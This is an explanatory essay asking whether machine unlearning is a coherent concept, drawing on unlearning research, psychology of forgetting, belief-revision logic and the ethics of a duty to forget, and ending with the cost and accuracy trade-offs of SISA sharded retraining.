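# Is machine unlearning a coherent concept?

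## What unlearning is meant to undo

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove from a trained AI model the effect of some of its training data, or some knowledge or ability it learned from that data. A patient may want this if she withdraws from a medical study after researchers have already trained models on her records. A company may want it if its chatbot can give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Deleting the records or web pages the model was trained on does little in either case, because what it learned from them is already in its parameters, and it doesn't use the original data when it runs.

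### How training leaves its mark

A modern model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. An image classifier, for example, receives a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "bus". Its parameters start at random values. The training program runs a small batch of labelled pictures through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error. It makes all those changes at once, then repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times. Training a language model works in much the same way, except that the "label" is the next word of a text.

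Training is hard to run backwards. Each picture shifts many parameters slightly, and all the other pictures shift the same parameters. How a picture shifts them depends on their values at that point, which depend on every earlier picture, and the shift in turn affects what every later picture does. So the picture isn't stored in any one place in the model. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, trace the difficulty to deep networks being highly nonconvex, which means roughly that the error has many valleys instead of one. A small difference early in training can lead to a different valley, and the final parameters contain no record of the route.

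The difference between training and learning further complicates unlearning, though it matters more for the concept than for the engineering. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe training as reducing the error on a finite set of examples. Learning reduces the expected error on the whole population from which those examples came, so that the model also does well on examples it has never processed. Training usually produces learning, but it need not. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points to experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which the labels were completely random. The usual training methods still reached over 90% accuracy on the training pictures. Random labels follow no general pattern, so the models can only have fitted the examples one by one.

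Ordinary training mixes general patterns with facts about particular examples. A classifier trained on ten thousand cat pictures learns to recognize cats in general, and it may also learn a few facts about particular pictures. If someone then asks for one picture to be removed, it isn't obvious how much of this learning the request covers.

### How the term began and spread

The term dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* described systems that could forget data "and their lineages". By lineage they meant everything derived from a piece of data, including backups, statistics, models fitted to it and the predictions of those models. In one of their examples, a member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show "Jeopardy!". The owner deleted the search from his history, but this didn't remove its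 lineage, and he kept getting news about the show on his phone.

"Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning" treats bad recommendations as a less serious problem than threats to privacy and security. Attackers had already inferred people's purchases from the output of recommendation engines. Attackers can also make a malware detector miss malware by slipping false examples into its training data. Once the operators find those examples, they quickly need a detector free of their influence, but one such detector, Zozzle, took more than a day to retrain.

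Cao and Yang's remedy was to make the learning depend on the data only through a few sums. Suppose a detector uses the share of malicious training scripts that contain a certain string, and 40 out of 200 do, a share of 0.20. To forget one of those 40 scripts, the operator subtracts it from both counts and gets 39 out of 199, about 0.196, exactly what a fresh count without the script would give. Zozzle could forget a sample this way in under a second. The method works less neatly for models that learn step by step, as deep networks do, because, as Cao and Yang note, removing one example may change one step and then every step after it.

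They also set the standard that the field has used ever since. They consider unlearning complete if the treated system gives the same prediction for every possible input as a system retrained from scratch without the data. The predictions don't have to be correct, so a mistake that both systems make counts as agreement.

Legal changes prompted research on machine unlearning. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten", and Cao and Yang report that Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results by that October. The EU later included a right to erasure in Article 17 of its General Data Protection Regulation. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) points out that the policymakers of 2014 were not thinking about machine learning, and that separating one person's contribution from everything else in a deep network turned out to be a different sort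 of task from removing a link. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) took up the problem in *Making AI Forget You* after the UK Biobank, which holds the genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers, emailed one of them to say that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers should no longer use their data. Thousands of models had already been trained on data from the Biobank.

The term "unlearning" has since spread well beyond privacy. Liu divides the motives into revoking access, as with private or copyrighted material, and correcting a model that has learned something undesirable. Triantafillou and colleagues list unlearning work on toxic language, hidden triggers planted by attackers, the style of particular artists, the Harry Potter books, and knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. That last use brought unlearning into AI safety,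 where the aim is often to remove a dangerous ability from a model before other people get access to the model.

These uses have different targets. Data deletion means removing the effect of specified training examples. Knowledge removal means removing a fact, a subject or a capability, regardless of which examples taught it. Some researchers, including Triantafillou and colleagues, would reserve the word "unlearning" for something close to knowledge removal and call data deletion "untraining".

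### The standard of success

Suppose a hospital has trained a model on the records of 10,000 patients and one of them withdraws. Her record is the forget set, the set of examples whose effect on the model should be removed. A forget set may also hold thousands of examples. The retraining reference is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from the other 9,999 records. Data deletion succeeds to the extent that the hospital ends up with that model or one that nobody could distinguish from it.

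Retraining can produce different models because training involves chance. The starting values and the order of the batches are random, so two runs on identical data give slightly different parameters. Cao and Yang required only that the system after unlearning match some model that retraining could have produced. Ginart and colleagues' stricter definition, known as exact unlearning, was the first to cover randomized training. It requires the deletion procedure to produce the same range of models as retraining would, each with the same probability.

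Retraining from scratch meets the requirement trivially, but it takes the full computation of a training run. Zhao and colleagues write that the only known exact methods for neural networks are retraining the whole model or, if the model was built in separate parts from the outset, retraining the affected parts. Every other method is approximate unlearning, which alters the existing model to bring it close to a retrained one with less computation.

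"Close" has a standard meaning too. Ginart and colleagues suggested it, and Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, extended it to long sequences of additions and deletions. It comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data may affect a published result. Write $D$ for the training data, $F$ for the forget set, $\mathcal{A}$ for the training procedure and $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearning procedure. Then $\mathcal{U}$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

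$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), F, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), F, D) \in R] + \delta$$

The definition applies to every property a model might have, such as predicting a high risk of diabetes for the withdrawn patient. Retraining without her record would produce a model with that property with some probability, and unlearning must produce one with nearly the same probability. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. For example, suppose retraining produces such a model 20% of the time, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$. Since $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.105, unlearning may then produce one between roughly 18.0% and 22.2% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are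 both zero, the two probabilities must be equal for every property, which is the definition of exact unlearning.

The standard compares the treated model with a retrained one, so the treated model may still be able to predict what was in the deleted record. If the other 9,999 records are enough to predict this patient's diabetes, the retrained model will predict it, and so should the treated one.

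It also leaves some choices open. Neel and colleagues distinguish between a guarantee that covers only the model the hospital publishes and one that covers everything it keeps, including working copies that may still bear traces of the deleted record. Their methods need less computation under the first, weaker guarantee. Liu asks who should choose $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and there is no agreed answer. The question rarely arises for most approximate methods on neural networks because, according to Zhao and colleagues, nobody knows in general which values these methods achieve.

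### How much one example contributes

How much there is to undo varies enormously from one example to the next. Feldman's memorization score gives a way to measure it. For a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$, a dataset $D$ and an example $i$ consisting of a picture $x_i$ and its label $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(\mathcal{A}, D, i) = \Pr_{h \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

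Here $h$ is a model produced by training. The first term is the chance that a model gives the picture its assigned label when the picture was in the training data. The second is the same chance when the picture was left out and nothing else changed. The score is the difference, so it measures how much training on an example affects the model's answer on that example. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

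Two invented examples show how much the score can vary. The first is an ordinary photograph of a tabby on a sofa, labelled "cat". Models trained on it label it "cat" with probability 0.95, and models trained without it do so with probability 0.90, because they learned from thousands of other cat photographs. Its score is the difference, 0.05. The second is a photograph of a bicycle mislabelled "violin". Models trained on it return "violin" with probability 0.95 because they have fitted the error, while models trained without it do so with probability 0.10, which gives a score of 0.85.

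By the retraining standard, a model that has unlearned the bicycle should nearly always stop labelling it a violin. A model retrained without the tabby would still label it "cat" nine times out of ten, so a perfect deletion of that photograph should change almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues call unlearning "unnecessary or trivial" for such examples, and in their experiments most methods did better on forget sets with lower memorization scores. After such a deletion, the request has been honoured by the usual standard, although the person who made it might feel cheated to find that the model still recognises the tabby.

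Correct examples can also have high scores. Feldman argues mainly that accurate learning often requires memorization, because real data have a long tail of rare cases. If a dataset contains only one photograph of an uncommon bird, a training procedure cannot tell from that photograph whether it shows a rare species, a fluke or a wrong label. A procedure that does not memorize such examples will do worse on the rare cases that turn up later. It seems to follow that the people whose records affect a model most will often be unusual, such as a patient with a rare disorder, and that removing their data may also make the model less accurate on others like them.

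The score measures the effect of removing one example while all the others stay in place, so removing many low-scoring examples together can still change the model a lot. Each of ten thousand cat pictures may score 0.05, yet a model trained without any of them would be poor at recognizing cats. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) adapts the score to language models and accounts for this by comparing the output for an example, on a logarithmic scale, between models trained on everything and models trained without the whole forget set.

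### What would make the idea incoherent

All these definitions assume that a developer trains a model once, applies unlearning once and then leaves it alone, but many models are not used this way. In continual learning, training continues as new data arrive, so deleted material can return under another name. In-context learning uses information in the prompt without changing the parameters, so a user can paste in the page whose effect the developer removed. A prompt can also cause suppression, in which the model stops showing knowledge that its parameters still hold. For example, Liu describes telling a chatbot to pretend that it does not know who Harry Potter is.

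So it is worth putting three questions to any supposed case of unlearning.

1. Is there a definite state that would count as success? The hospital can name one, the model trained on the other 9,999 records. It is less clear what a model without Joe Biden would be, and Liu asks whether removing him also means removing the colour of his cat.
2. Could anyone tell that the state had been reached? Those who might want to know include the company that did the work, an auditor with access to the parameters, and a patient who can do no more than send the model questions.
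3. Would it last, through further training, new documents, and users who supply or work out what was missing?

Answers to these questions can fail in different ways, and arguments about unlearning often confuse them. Calling unlearning incoherent means claiming that nothing would count as having done it, which is a much stronger claim than calling it infeasible. Ginart and colleagues observe that every learning algorithm supports deletion by retraining, and they conclude that the difficulty is computational. Retraining has a definite result even if the company can't afford to do it.

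Unlearning can be infeasible even with unlimited computing power. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study the case where the person doing the deletion has only the trained model and the examples to forget. One of their examples is a learner that returns the leftmost positive example on a line. If one dataset has positives at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9, both produce the same model, 3. Deleting the point at 3 and retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. Someone who has only the model and the deleted point cannot know which is right, because the model doesn't retain the other positive examples. There is still a right answer in each case, determined by the model together with its training data.

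An unlearning procedure can meet a formal definition and still be useless. The definition that Radić and colleagues work with compares the treated model with a retrained model that has gone through the same procedure with nothing to forget. A procedure that ignores its input and always returns the same blank model passes this test, since the two results are identical. Radić and colleagues therefore add a condition that a request to forget nothing must leave a model nearly as it was. In *Machine Unlearning*, the survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) likewise lists effectiveness, efficiency and utility as distinct requirements. The procedure should remove the information, finish in reasonable time, and leave the model able to do its job on the remaining data. A method can fail on efficiency or utility without casting doubt on the concept of unlearning. The concept itself would be in doubt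 only if effectiveness could not be defined in some cases, because nobody could say what removing the information would mean.

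## Forgetting in people and in logic

Psychologists were arguing about what it takes to remove something from memory long before anyone trained a neural network. A man who cannot recall his first teacher's name says he has forgotten it, whether the name is gone from his memory or still there but out of reach. If it is still there, he is more like a suppressed model than a retrained one.

### Lost memories and lost access

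Michaelian (2010), in *The Epistemology of Forgetting*, calls a memory unavailable if the record no longer exists. He calls it inaccessible if the record exists but the person cannot retrieve it with the current cues. He holds that most forgetting is loss of access, and he takes his evidence from the psychologists Bjork and Vanhuele. They noted that people recognise forgotten items at rates far above chance, relearn them unusually fast, and sometimes recall them when cues from the original occasion return.

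Bjork and Vanhuele concluded that information stays in long-term memory "essentially forever" once it is properly stored. Their evidence shows only that many forgotten items leave some trace. An item that nobody recognises, recalls or relearns faster than new material might be gone.

Losing access to a memory can be enough for some purposes. Michaelian argues that forgetting benefits people by clearing away clutter, and he cites a woman known as AJ, who could describe in detail what had happened to her on almost any date. Her memories set each other off in long chains that she couldn't stop. Forgetting can spare most people this without erasing the records, but someone who wants her medical history out of a model is asking for more than lost access.

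Whether forgetting is permanent depends partly on its cause. Bernecker (2018), in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, describes two explanations. Memory traces weaken with time according to decay theory, while interference theory says that other learning disrupts or obscures them, as when a new telephone number makes an old one harder to recall. A trace that has decayed completely can't be recovered, but the right cue may bring back a memory that has only suffered interference. Decay is hard to test by itself because other things always happen between learning and recall. Psychologists now tend to think that both processes occur, perhaps in different proportions in different parts of the brain. Bernecker adds that people usually can't tell whether something they have forgotten is deleted or just inaccessible.

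An outside observer may not be able to tell either. In *Forgetting*, for which Davis, Loftus and colleagues (2007) each wrote a short essay on the term, Davis considers what he calls the strong form of forgetting, the total erasure of a memory. To establish it, a scientist would have to identify every cellular and molecular change that occurred when the memory formed and show that each had reversed, because any residue might be enough for some clever test to bring the memory back. Davis imagines a very simple organism that stores a memory only by growing one new connection between nerve cells, so the memory is gone if the connection disappears. Nobody could make such measurements on a real organism when he wrote, and he doubted that anyone ever would on a complex one. He concluded that strong forgetting is not a useful scientific concept because "it probably can never be proven".

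His conclusion conflates two of the questions that apply to unlearning. Davis's definition describes a definite state, in which every change has reversed, though nobody could tell whether a brain had reached it. That is a good reason for a laboratory to study something else, but it doesn't make the idea of erasure incoherent.

Loftus describes an attempt to answer the same question by experiment. A witness sees a car go through a red light, later hears somebody call the light green, and from then on remembers it as green. The memory of the red light may have changed, or it may have survived but become harder to recall. Some psychologists thought neither had happened, and that misled witnesses who had no memory of the light were just repeating what they had heard.

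One test leaves the false answer out of the choices. People see a stop sign, later hear it described as a yield sign, and then choose between a stop sign and a no-parking sign. If the false description did no harm to their memory, they should do as well as people who never heard it. Some studies of this kind found that they did, but others, including one with pre-school children, found that they did worse. Worse performance is evidence of some sort of damage, but it doesn't show whether the memory was altered or became inaccessible. Loftus reports that research on what happens to the original memories declined in the 1990s, perhaps because it was so hard to prove that a memory had gone.

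Frise (2018), in *Forgetting*, thinks that forgetting does not require even loss of access. Suppose someone decides in the morning to call a friend at noon, but at noon is too busy to think of it. They have forgotten to call, yet the intention was neither erased nor inaccessible, since an alarm would have brought it back. On Frise's theory, a person forgets something at a given time if she has learned it, fails to access it at that time, and either intends to access it or cannot. Forgetting comes in degrees and is compatible with knowledge. A quiz contestant who has "James Monroe" on the tip of her tongue is forgetting the name of the fifth American president while still knowing it.

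Frise's theory fits the way people use the word "forgetting", which is a reason not to rely on the word when discussing machines. A momentary lapse counts as forgetting, but nobody would accept it as unlearning. However, his requirement that forgetting involve a failure of *internal* access does apply to machines. A man who can't recall what he did a year ago has still forgotten it while he watches a video of it. Similarly, a model that answers from a deleted page in its prompt hasn't thereby shown that its parameters still held the page.

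### What relearning saves

Hermann Ebbinghaus found a way to detect memories that a person can't recall. In the experiments he published in 1885, he was his own only subject. He learned lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them without a mistake, waited, and then learned the same lists again. If $L$ is the effort it took to learn a list and $R$ is the effort it took to relearn it, the saving is

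$$\text{saving} = \frac{L - R}{L} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a student needs 20 readings to learn a list. A month later she scores zero on a recall test, but she needs only 12 readings to relearn the list, a saving of 40%. Ebbinghaus tested himself, measuring time instead of readings, and saved about 58% after twenty minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month.

The student may relearn the old list faster partly because she has become better at learning lists in general, so she should also learn a new list of equal difficulty. If the new list takes her 18 readings, the fair comparison is between 18 and the 12 she needed to relearn the old one, and the saving due to the old list falls to a third. Relearning tests on AI models make the same kind of comparison, using a model that never had the knowledge as the baseline.

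The evidence is also lopsided, because Ebbinghaus's method can show that some of a memory remains but can't quite show that all of it is gone. A saving beyond what general practice can explain shows that some of the original learning survived. A saving of zero could mean complete erasure, or it could mean that the remaining trace was too weak to speed up the learning by a measurable amount.

### Responses that come back

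Animal experiments are a closer parallel to unlearning, because an experimenter can try to undo what an animal has learned. If a rat hears a tone just before a mild electric shock, it comes to fear the tone. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock, the fear fades. Psychologists call this extinction, and it seems to remove what the rat first learned.

An influential model of learning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, implies just that. In its simplest form, with a single signal, the strength $V$ of the association between tone and shock changes on each trial by

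$$\Delta V = k(\lambda - V)$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 if the shock follows and 0 if it doesn't, and $k$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose fear conditioning has brought $V$ up to 1 and $k$ is 0.3. Without the shock, $V$ falls to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.343, and after twenty trials it is below 0.001. In the model, the rat is then practically indistinguishable from one that never heard the tone with a shock.

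Real rats don't behave this way. Mark Bouton and Dale King reported in 1983 that rats which had learned to fear a tone in one chamber, and had lost the fear in another, became afraid of the tone again when they returned to the first chamber, even though they had received no more shocks. Bouton called this effect renewal. Pavlov had observed that extinguished responses also recover after a rest, and a single shock without the tone can revive a rat's fear of the tone. Retraining with the tone and shock together often restores the fear faster than the original training produced it, which is a saving in Ebbinghaus's sense.

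Bouton proposes that extinction adds a second lesson and leaves much of the first in place. The tone then has two meanings, and the rat relies on its surroundings to settle which one applies. The lesson that the tone is safe is tied more closely to the place where the rat learned it than the lesson that the tone is dangerous. This would explain why fear can also return in a third chamber that the rat associates with neither lesson. Bouton applied the idea to people in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (2002). A fear that a patient has lost in a therapist's office may return somewhere else.

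The returning fear is sometimes weaker than the original, so extinction may erase part of the first lesson. But these experiments show that a response can disappear completely in one setting while at least some of the learning behind it remains. A company that trains a model to refuse questions it used to answer is in a similar position to Bouton's experimenter at the end of extinction. The refusals may mean that the knowledge has gone, or that the model has learned to refuse under the conditions in which the company trained and tested it.

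### Giving up one belief

All this evidence concerns whether a memory is still there. A separate problem is what should remain once a belief has gone, and even a perfectly rational person whose beliefs could all be inspected would face it. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave the standard treatment in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had come to the problem partly through law. When a parliament wants to repeal a rule, the remaining rules may still imply it, so deleting that rule alone would leave the law unchanged.

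Their theory represents a person's beliefs as a set $K$ of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. If Ana believes that a restaurant's lights are on ($p$) and that the restaurant is open if its lights are on ($p \rightarrow q$), then she also believes that the restaurant is open ($q$). Suppose she has to give up $q$. The three logicians call this contraction and write the result as $K \div q$. Ana stops believing that the restaurant is open, but she doesn't come to believe that it is closed or take on any other new belief.

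She can't give up $q$ alone, because $p$ and $p \rightarrow q$ together imply it. She also has to give up her belief about the lights, her belief that lights mean the restaurant is open, or both. Logic doesn't determine which. If she has just looked through the window, she will probably keep her belief about the lights and doubt the rule. If she knows the owner's habits well but saw the lights an hour ago, she may do the reverse.

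Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson build the choice into their construction. They take every subset of $K$ that is as large as possible without implying $q$. One such subset keeps Ana's belief about the lights, and another keeps her rule. A selection function then picks the best of these subsets, and Ana keeps the beliefs that all the chosen subsets share. They proved that this construction yields exactly the operations that obey six basic postulates. Many selection functions meet the postulates, so two rational people with the same beliefs could contract by the same sentence and end up with different beliefs. Gärdenfors later proposed that the choice should depend on how entrenched each belief is, meaning roughly how reluctant the person would be to give it up.

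Data deletion avoids this choice. A hospital that deletes a patient's record specifies the training data, which act as the premises, and retraining determines what follows from them. Knowledge removal starts from a conclusion. Suppose a developer wants a model not to know that a certain politician is married. The model also knows the date of her wedding and the name of her husband, and either fact implies that she is married. The developer has to decide what else to remove, and different decisions lead to different models, each of which would satisfy the request. The request is incomplete until somebody makes that decision, but it is still coherent.

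The comparison with logic is limited because a neural network doesn't hold a list of sentences and may fail to draw conclusions that its knowledge supports. A developer might therefore leave the wedding date in place without causing a problem until a user asked the right question.

### Cleopatra's child

One of the six postulates, called recovery, bears directly on what it means to undo something. It requires that if a person gives up a belief and then accepts it again, she gets back everything she lost along the way. In symbols, with $\mathrm{Cn}$ standing for all the logical consequences of a set,

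$$K \subseteq \mathrm{Cn}\big((K \div q) \cup \{q\}\big)$$

The motive is that nobody should give up more beliefs than she has to. If accepting $q$ again fails to restore some other belief, perhaps she gave up too much when she dropped $q$.

Suppose Ana gave up her belief about the lights and kept her rule. She then hears that the restaurant is open after all. By the recovery postulate, she must also believe again that the lights are on. Her original belief about the lights implied, in the theory's logic, "if the restaurant is open, the lights are on". She never gave up this conditional, and she could keep it because it doesn't imply that the restaurant is open. Together with the news that the restaurant is open, it implies that the lights are on.

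Sven Ove Hansson published a counterexample to the recovery postulate in 1991. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells him that the book is a historical novel, so he stops believing that she had a child at all. Later he learns from a reliable source that she did have a child, and it seems reasonable for him to believe only that. But the recovery postulate requires him to go back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter, although his only source for this was a novel.

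Let $s$ stand for "Cleopatra had a son" and $d$ for "Cleopatra had a daughter". The reader gives up $s \vee d$, the belief that she had a son or a daughter. Adding $s \vee d$ back restores $s$ only if he kept the conditional $(s \vee d) \rightarrow s$, which is equivalent to $d \rightarrow s$. It restores $d$ as well only if he kept $s \rightarrow d$. Together these mean he still believes that Cleopatra had either both a son and a daughter or neither. His only reason to believe this is the novel. He has stopped believing that Cleopatra had a child, but because he kept this belief, learning that she had one would lead him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

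Makinson replied in 1997 that examples like this one rely on information that $K$ leaves out, the reasons why the reader holds each belief. If we have only a set of sentences, he argued, recovery is a sensible requirement. Hansson instead starts from a belief base, a list of the beliefs that a person holds in their own right, and derives everything else from it. If the reader's list contains $s$ and $d$, giving up $s \vee d$ means removing both. When the reader later hears that Cleopatra had a child, he believes only that, so recovery fails, as it seems it should.

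Hansson and Makinson disagree about how to represent beliefs, but on either view the right result in the Cleopatra case depends on where the beliefs came from. The retraining reference likewise depends on a list of training examples, which the model's parameters don't contain. A belief base can still leave a choice. If Ana's list contains $p$ and $p \rightarrow q$, she has to decide which to strike out to give up $q$. Knowing the sources removes that choice only when someone has said which source to discard, as the friend did by telling the reader that the book was a novel.

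### A duty to forget

People often ask each other to forget things, and Basu (2022) argues in *The Importance of Forgetting* that we sometimes have a duty to do so, particularly when we learned those things through a violation of someone's privacy. In one of her examples, an employer looks up a job applicant's publications and comes across intimate photographs that a former partner has posted. Basu's argument starts from the claim that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, even if we never say it. She adds that who we are depends partly on the stories others hold about us. Everyone has an interest in being able to outgrow an old story, and other people can make that harder by never letting go of it.

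The duty is *prima facie*, meaning that a weightier consideration can override it. For example, the public's right to know about official misconduct may outweigh the duty even when the information came from a breach of privacy.

Basu distinguishes no-trace forgetting, in which nothing of the memory remains, from archival forgetting, in which it fades into the background but can return. She also describes siloing, in which people keep a memory from affecting the rest of their thinking. She doubts that no-trace forgetting ever happens. Roman authorities sometimes tried to erase a disgraced person from the historical record, but whoever directs such a purge has to remember what to destroy. Basu also points out that if a purge had ever succeeded completely, we wouldn't know about it.

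An obvious objection to a duty to forget is that people can't forget on command. Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. Basu calls the worry about control a "red herring". She argues that we blame people for what they believe and for what they forget, and that we have some indirect control over both. For example, memories often fade when people don't dwell on them.

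Experiments give her some support. Bernecker describes studies of directed forgetting, in which people learn some material and the experimenter tells half of them to forget it. In one study, those told to forget later recalled about 24% fewer events from their own previous week than the others did. In another, they recalled 11% fewer words from a list. Psychologists explain the effect as a temporary inhibition of retrieval, so the participants were controlling their access to the memories. This supports Basu's case for archival forgetting and siloing, but it is not evidence that anyone can choose to forget without trace.

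### Dorian's request

Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, apply Basu's argument to AI models. They imagine Dorian, an entrepreneur and skilled gardener who is falsely accused of fraud on anonymous forums. The posts later come down and the story never spreads, but by then a developer has collected them as training data for a language model. Because Dorian's name is unusual, the model links it firmly to the allegations, and its outputs mention them even when users ask about something else. Dorian asks the developer to make the model forget them.

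Aslam and colleagues distinguish three things he might get.

1. The developer could give him a model that never knew the allegations, or one that has forgotten them exactly, as if it had never known them. Retraining without the posts would do this, as would leaving them out from the start. Stability AI did something of the kind when it filtered explicit images from the data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0.
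2. The model could forget imperfectly. This is what approximate unlearning offers, and the allegations might resurface.
3. The model could go on knowing the allegations without acting on them, for instance because a filter blocks any answer that mentions them. GitHub took this approach when its programming assistant, Copilot, reproduced public code almost word for word. It added a filter to block exact matches and left the model as it was.

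Aslam and colleagues don't regard the third as forgetting in the strict sense, and they think Dorian could reasonably reject it even if the filter never failed. They compare it to a state that collects detailed information about where its citizens go and promises never to use or share it. The citizens object to the state having the information at all.

The three options resemble Basu's no-trace, archival and siloed forgetting, though the imperfect kind does so only loosely. A person has lost touch with an archived memory but could still recall it in full. Approximate unlearning tries to change what the parameters hold, and what survives may be only part of the original. "Imperfectly" also covers everything from a faint trace to almost complete recall, so promising it commits a developer to very little. Aslam and colleagues want developers to state which kind of forgetting they are aiming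 for and to justify anything weaker than the first.

They also draw a moral conclusion from the difference between models and people. Unlike Basu, they rely on the principle that ought implies can. It would be unreasonable to demand that a friend forget an embarrassing episode exactly, because human memory doesn't allow it. A developer can retrain a model, at least in principle, so Dorian's demand may be legitimate. They argue that stronger forms of forgetting have become possible and "may now also be obligatory".

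If ought implies can, then inability is an excuse, and a developer who can retrain the model doesn't have that excuse. It doesn't follow that the developer has the duty, any more than being able to give away a house obliges the owner to do so. The duty needs some other basis, and Basu's argument isn't enough by itself, because it concerns how people think of one another, and a language model doesn't hold Dorian in contempt. Dorian has a more plausible complaint against the developer, for continuing to run a system that repeats a slander to anyone who mentions his name. A reliable filter might address that complaint, so the case for exact forgetting depends heavily on the comparison with the state and its records.

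### No one can retrain a person

The comparison with human forgetting fails at the point that matters most for the concept of unlearning. Nobody can raise a person again from infancy, with the same upbringing minus one evening, to see what they would have been like without it. Psychologists use other comparisons, such as a new list of syllables or a group of people who never heard the false description. These can show that a memory has left some effect, but not what the same person would have been like without the memory. A developer who still has the training data and the program can produce the model that would have existed without the data to be forgotten. Davis and Loftus's pessimism about proving that a memory has gone therefore doesn't transfer directly to machines.

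Even Davis's total erasure is a different state from the retraining reference. He wanted everything that the memory had changed to return to its original condition. A developer could do this to a model by restoring a copy of the parameters saved just before training reached the posts about Dorian. That copy would contain nothing about the allegations, but it would also lack everything that the model learned afterwards. Retraining without the posts produces a model that has learned from all the other data. In Davis's imaginary organism, which has a single new connection, the two states are the same because the organism has learned nothing else.

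Retraining settles Dorian's case neatly because Aslam and colleagues put the allegations in a few posts and nowhere else, so removing the posts removes the knowledge. If a newspaper had repeated the story, a model retrained without the posts might still have learned it from the newspaper. Dorian could ask the developer to remove the article too, and then any court filing or interview that referred to it. He might eventually ask for the allegation itself to be removed, whatever its source. The developer would then, like Ana outside the restaurant, have to decide what other knowledge to remove with it.

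## Retraining without the data

Retraining would settle Dorian's case, but a company that receives deletion requests every day can't retrain a large model for each one. It can instead organise the training in advance so that each deletion requires repeating only a small part of it.

### Twenty small models instead of one

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to do this called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Suppose a hospital has a million patient records.

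1. The hospital divides the records at random into 20 shards of 50,000, with each record in one shard only.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so a record can affect only one of them.
3. It divides each shard into slices, say 50 slices of 1,000 records. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves a copy of the parameters, then trains on the first two slices together and saves another copy, and so on until the model has trained on all 50.
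4. When a doctor asks for a diagnosis, all 20 models answer and the majority wins.

Now a patient withdraws, and her record is in slice 30 of shard 7. The hospital loads the model it saved after slice 29 of that shard and repeats the training from there without it. The other 19 models don't need to change because they were not trained on her record. The hospital retrains on at most 50,000 records instead of nearly a million.

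The result meets the definition of exact unlearning, at least when requests don't depend on what earlier models revealed. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) makes this condition explicit. The vote in step 4 must not be trained on the records, or the hospital would have to remove their influence from that too. Bourtoule and colleagues tried training an extra model to weight the votes, but the gain in accuracy was too small to justify the extra retraining.

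SISA reduces the computation needed for deletion partly by changing what the hospital has to reproduce. The retraining reference is now a set of 20 voting models instead of one large network. This change is legitimate, but the hospital has to choose it before training, so SISA can't help a company that has already trained a single network on everything.

### What the savings amount to

Slicing saves less than one might expect. If a withdrawn record is equally likely to be in any of $R$ slices, the expected cost of retraining a shard, as a fraction of the cost of training it from the beginning, is

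$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

With 50 slices, the average is about 67%, as if the hospital retrained on 33,700 records instead of 50,000. Adding more slices cannot bring the average below two thirds, because the hospital has to repeat the late stages of training wherever the record was, and those stages cover almost the whole shard and take the most work.

Sharding saves much more, but only while requests are few. Suppose 20 patients withdraw and the hospital handles them together. Each request misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so the shard escapes all 20 with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. On average, then, the requests affect

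$$20 \times (1 - 0.95^{20}) \approx 12.8$$

shards. Leaving slices aside, the hospital retrains on about 641,000 records, which saves just over a third of the work of retraining everything once. If it handled the requests one at a time, it would retrain on about 50,000 records 20 times, a million altogether. Waiting for a batch is cheaper, but the first patient to withdraw then has to wait for the twentieth. With 60 requests in a batch, about 19 of the 20 shards need retraining, and almost nothing is left of the saving. This fits the rule that Bourtoule and colleagues give, that SISA pays off while there are fewer than three requests per shard. They expect real requests to be much rarer than that, and cite figures from Google which suggest about one for every million items.

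SISA also lowers accuracy. It was tested with 20 shards of 50 slices each on shopping records (Purchase), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet.

| Dataset | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

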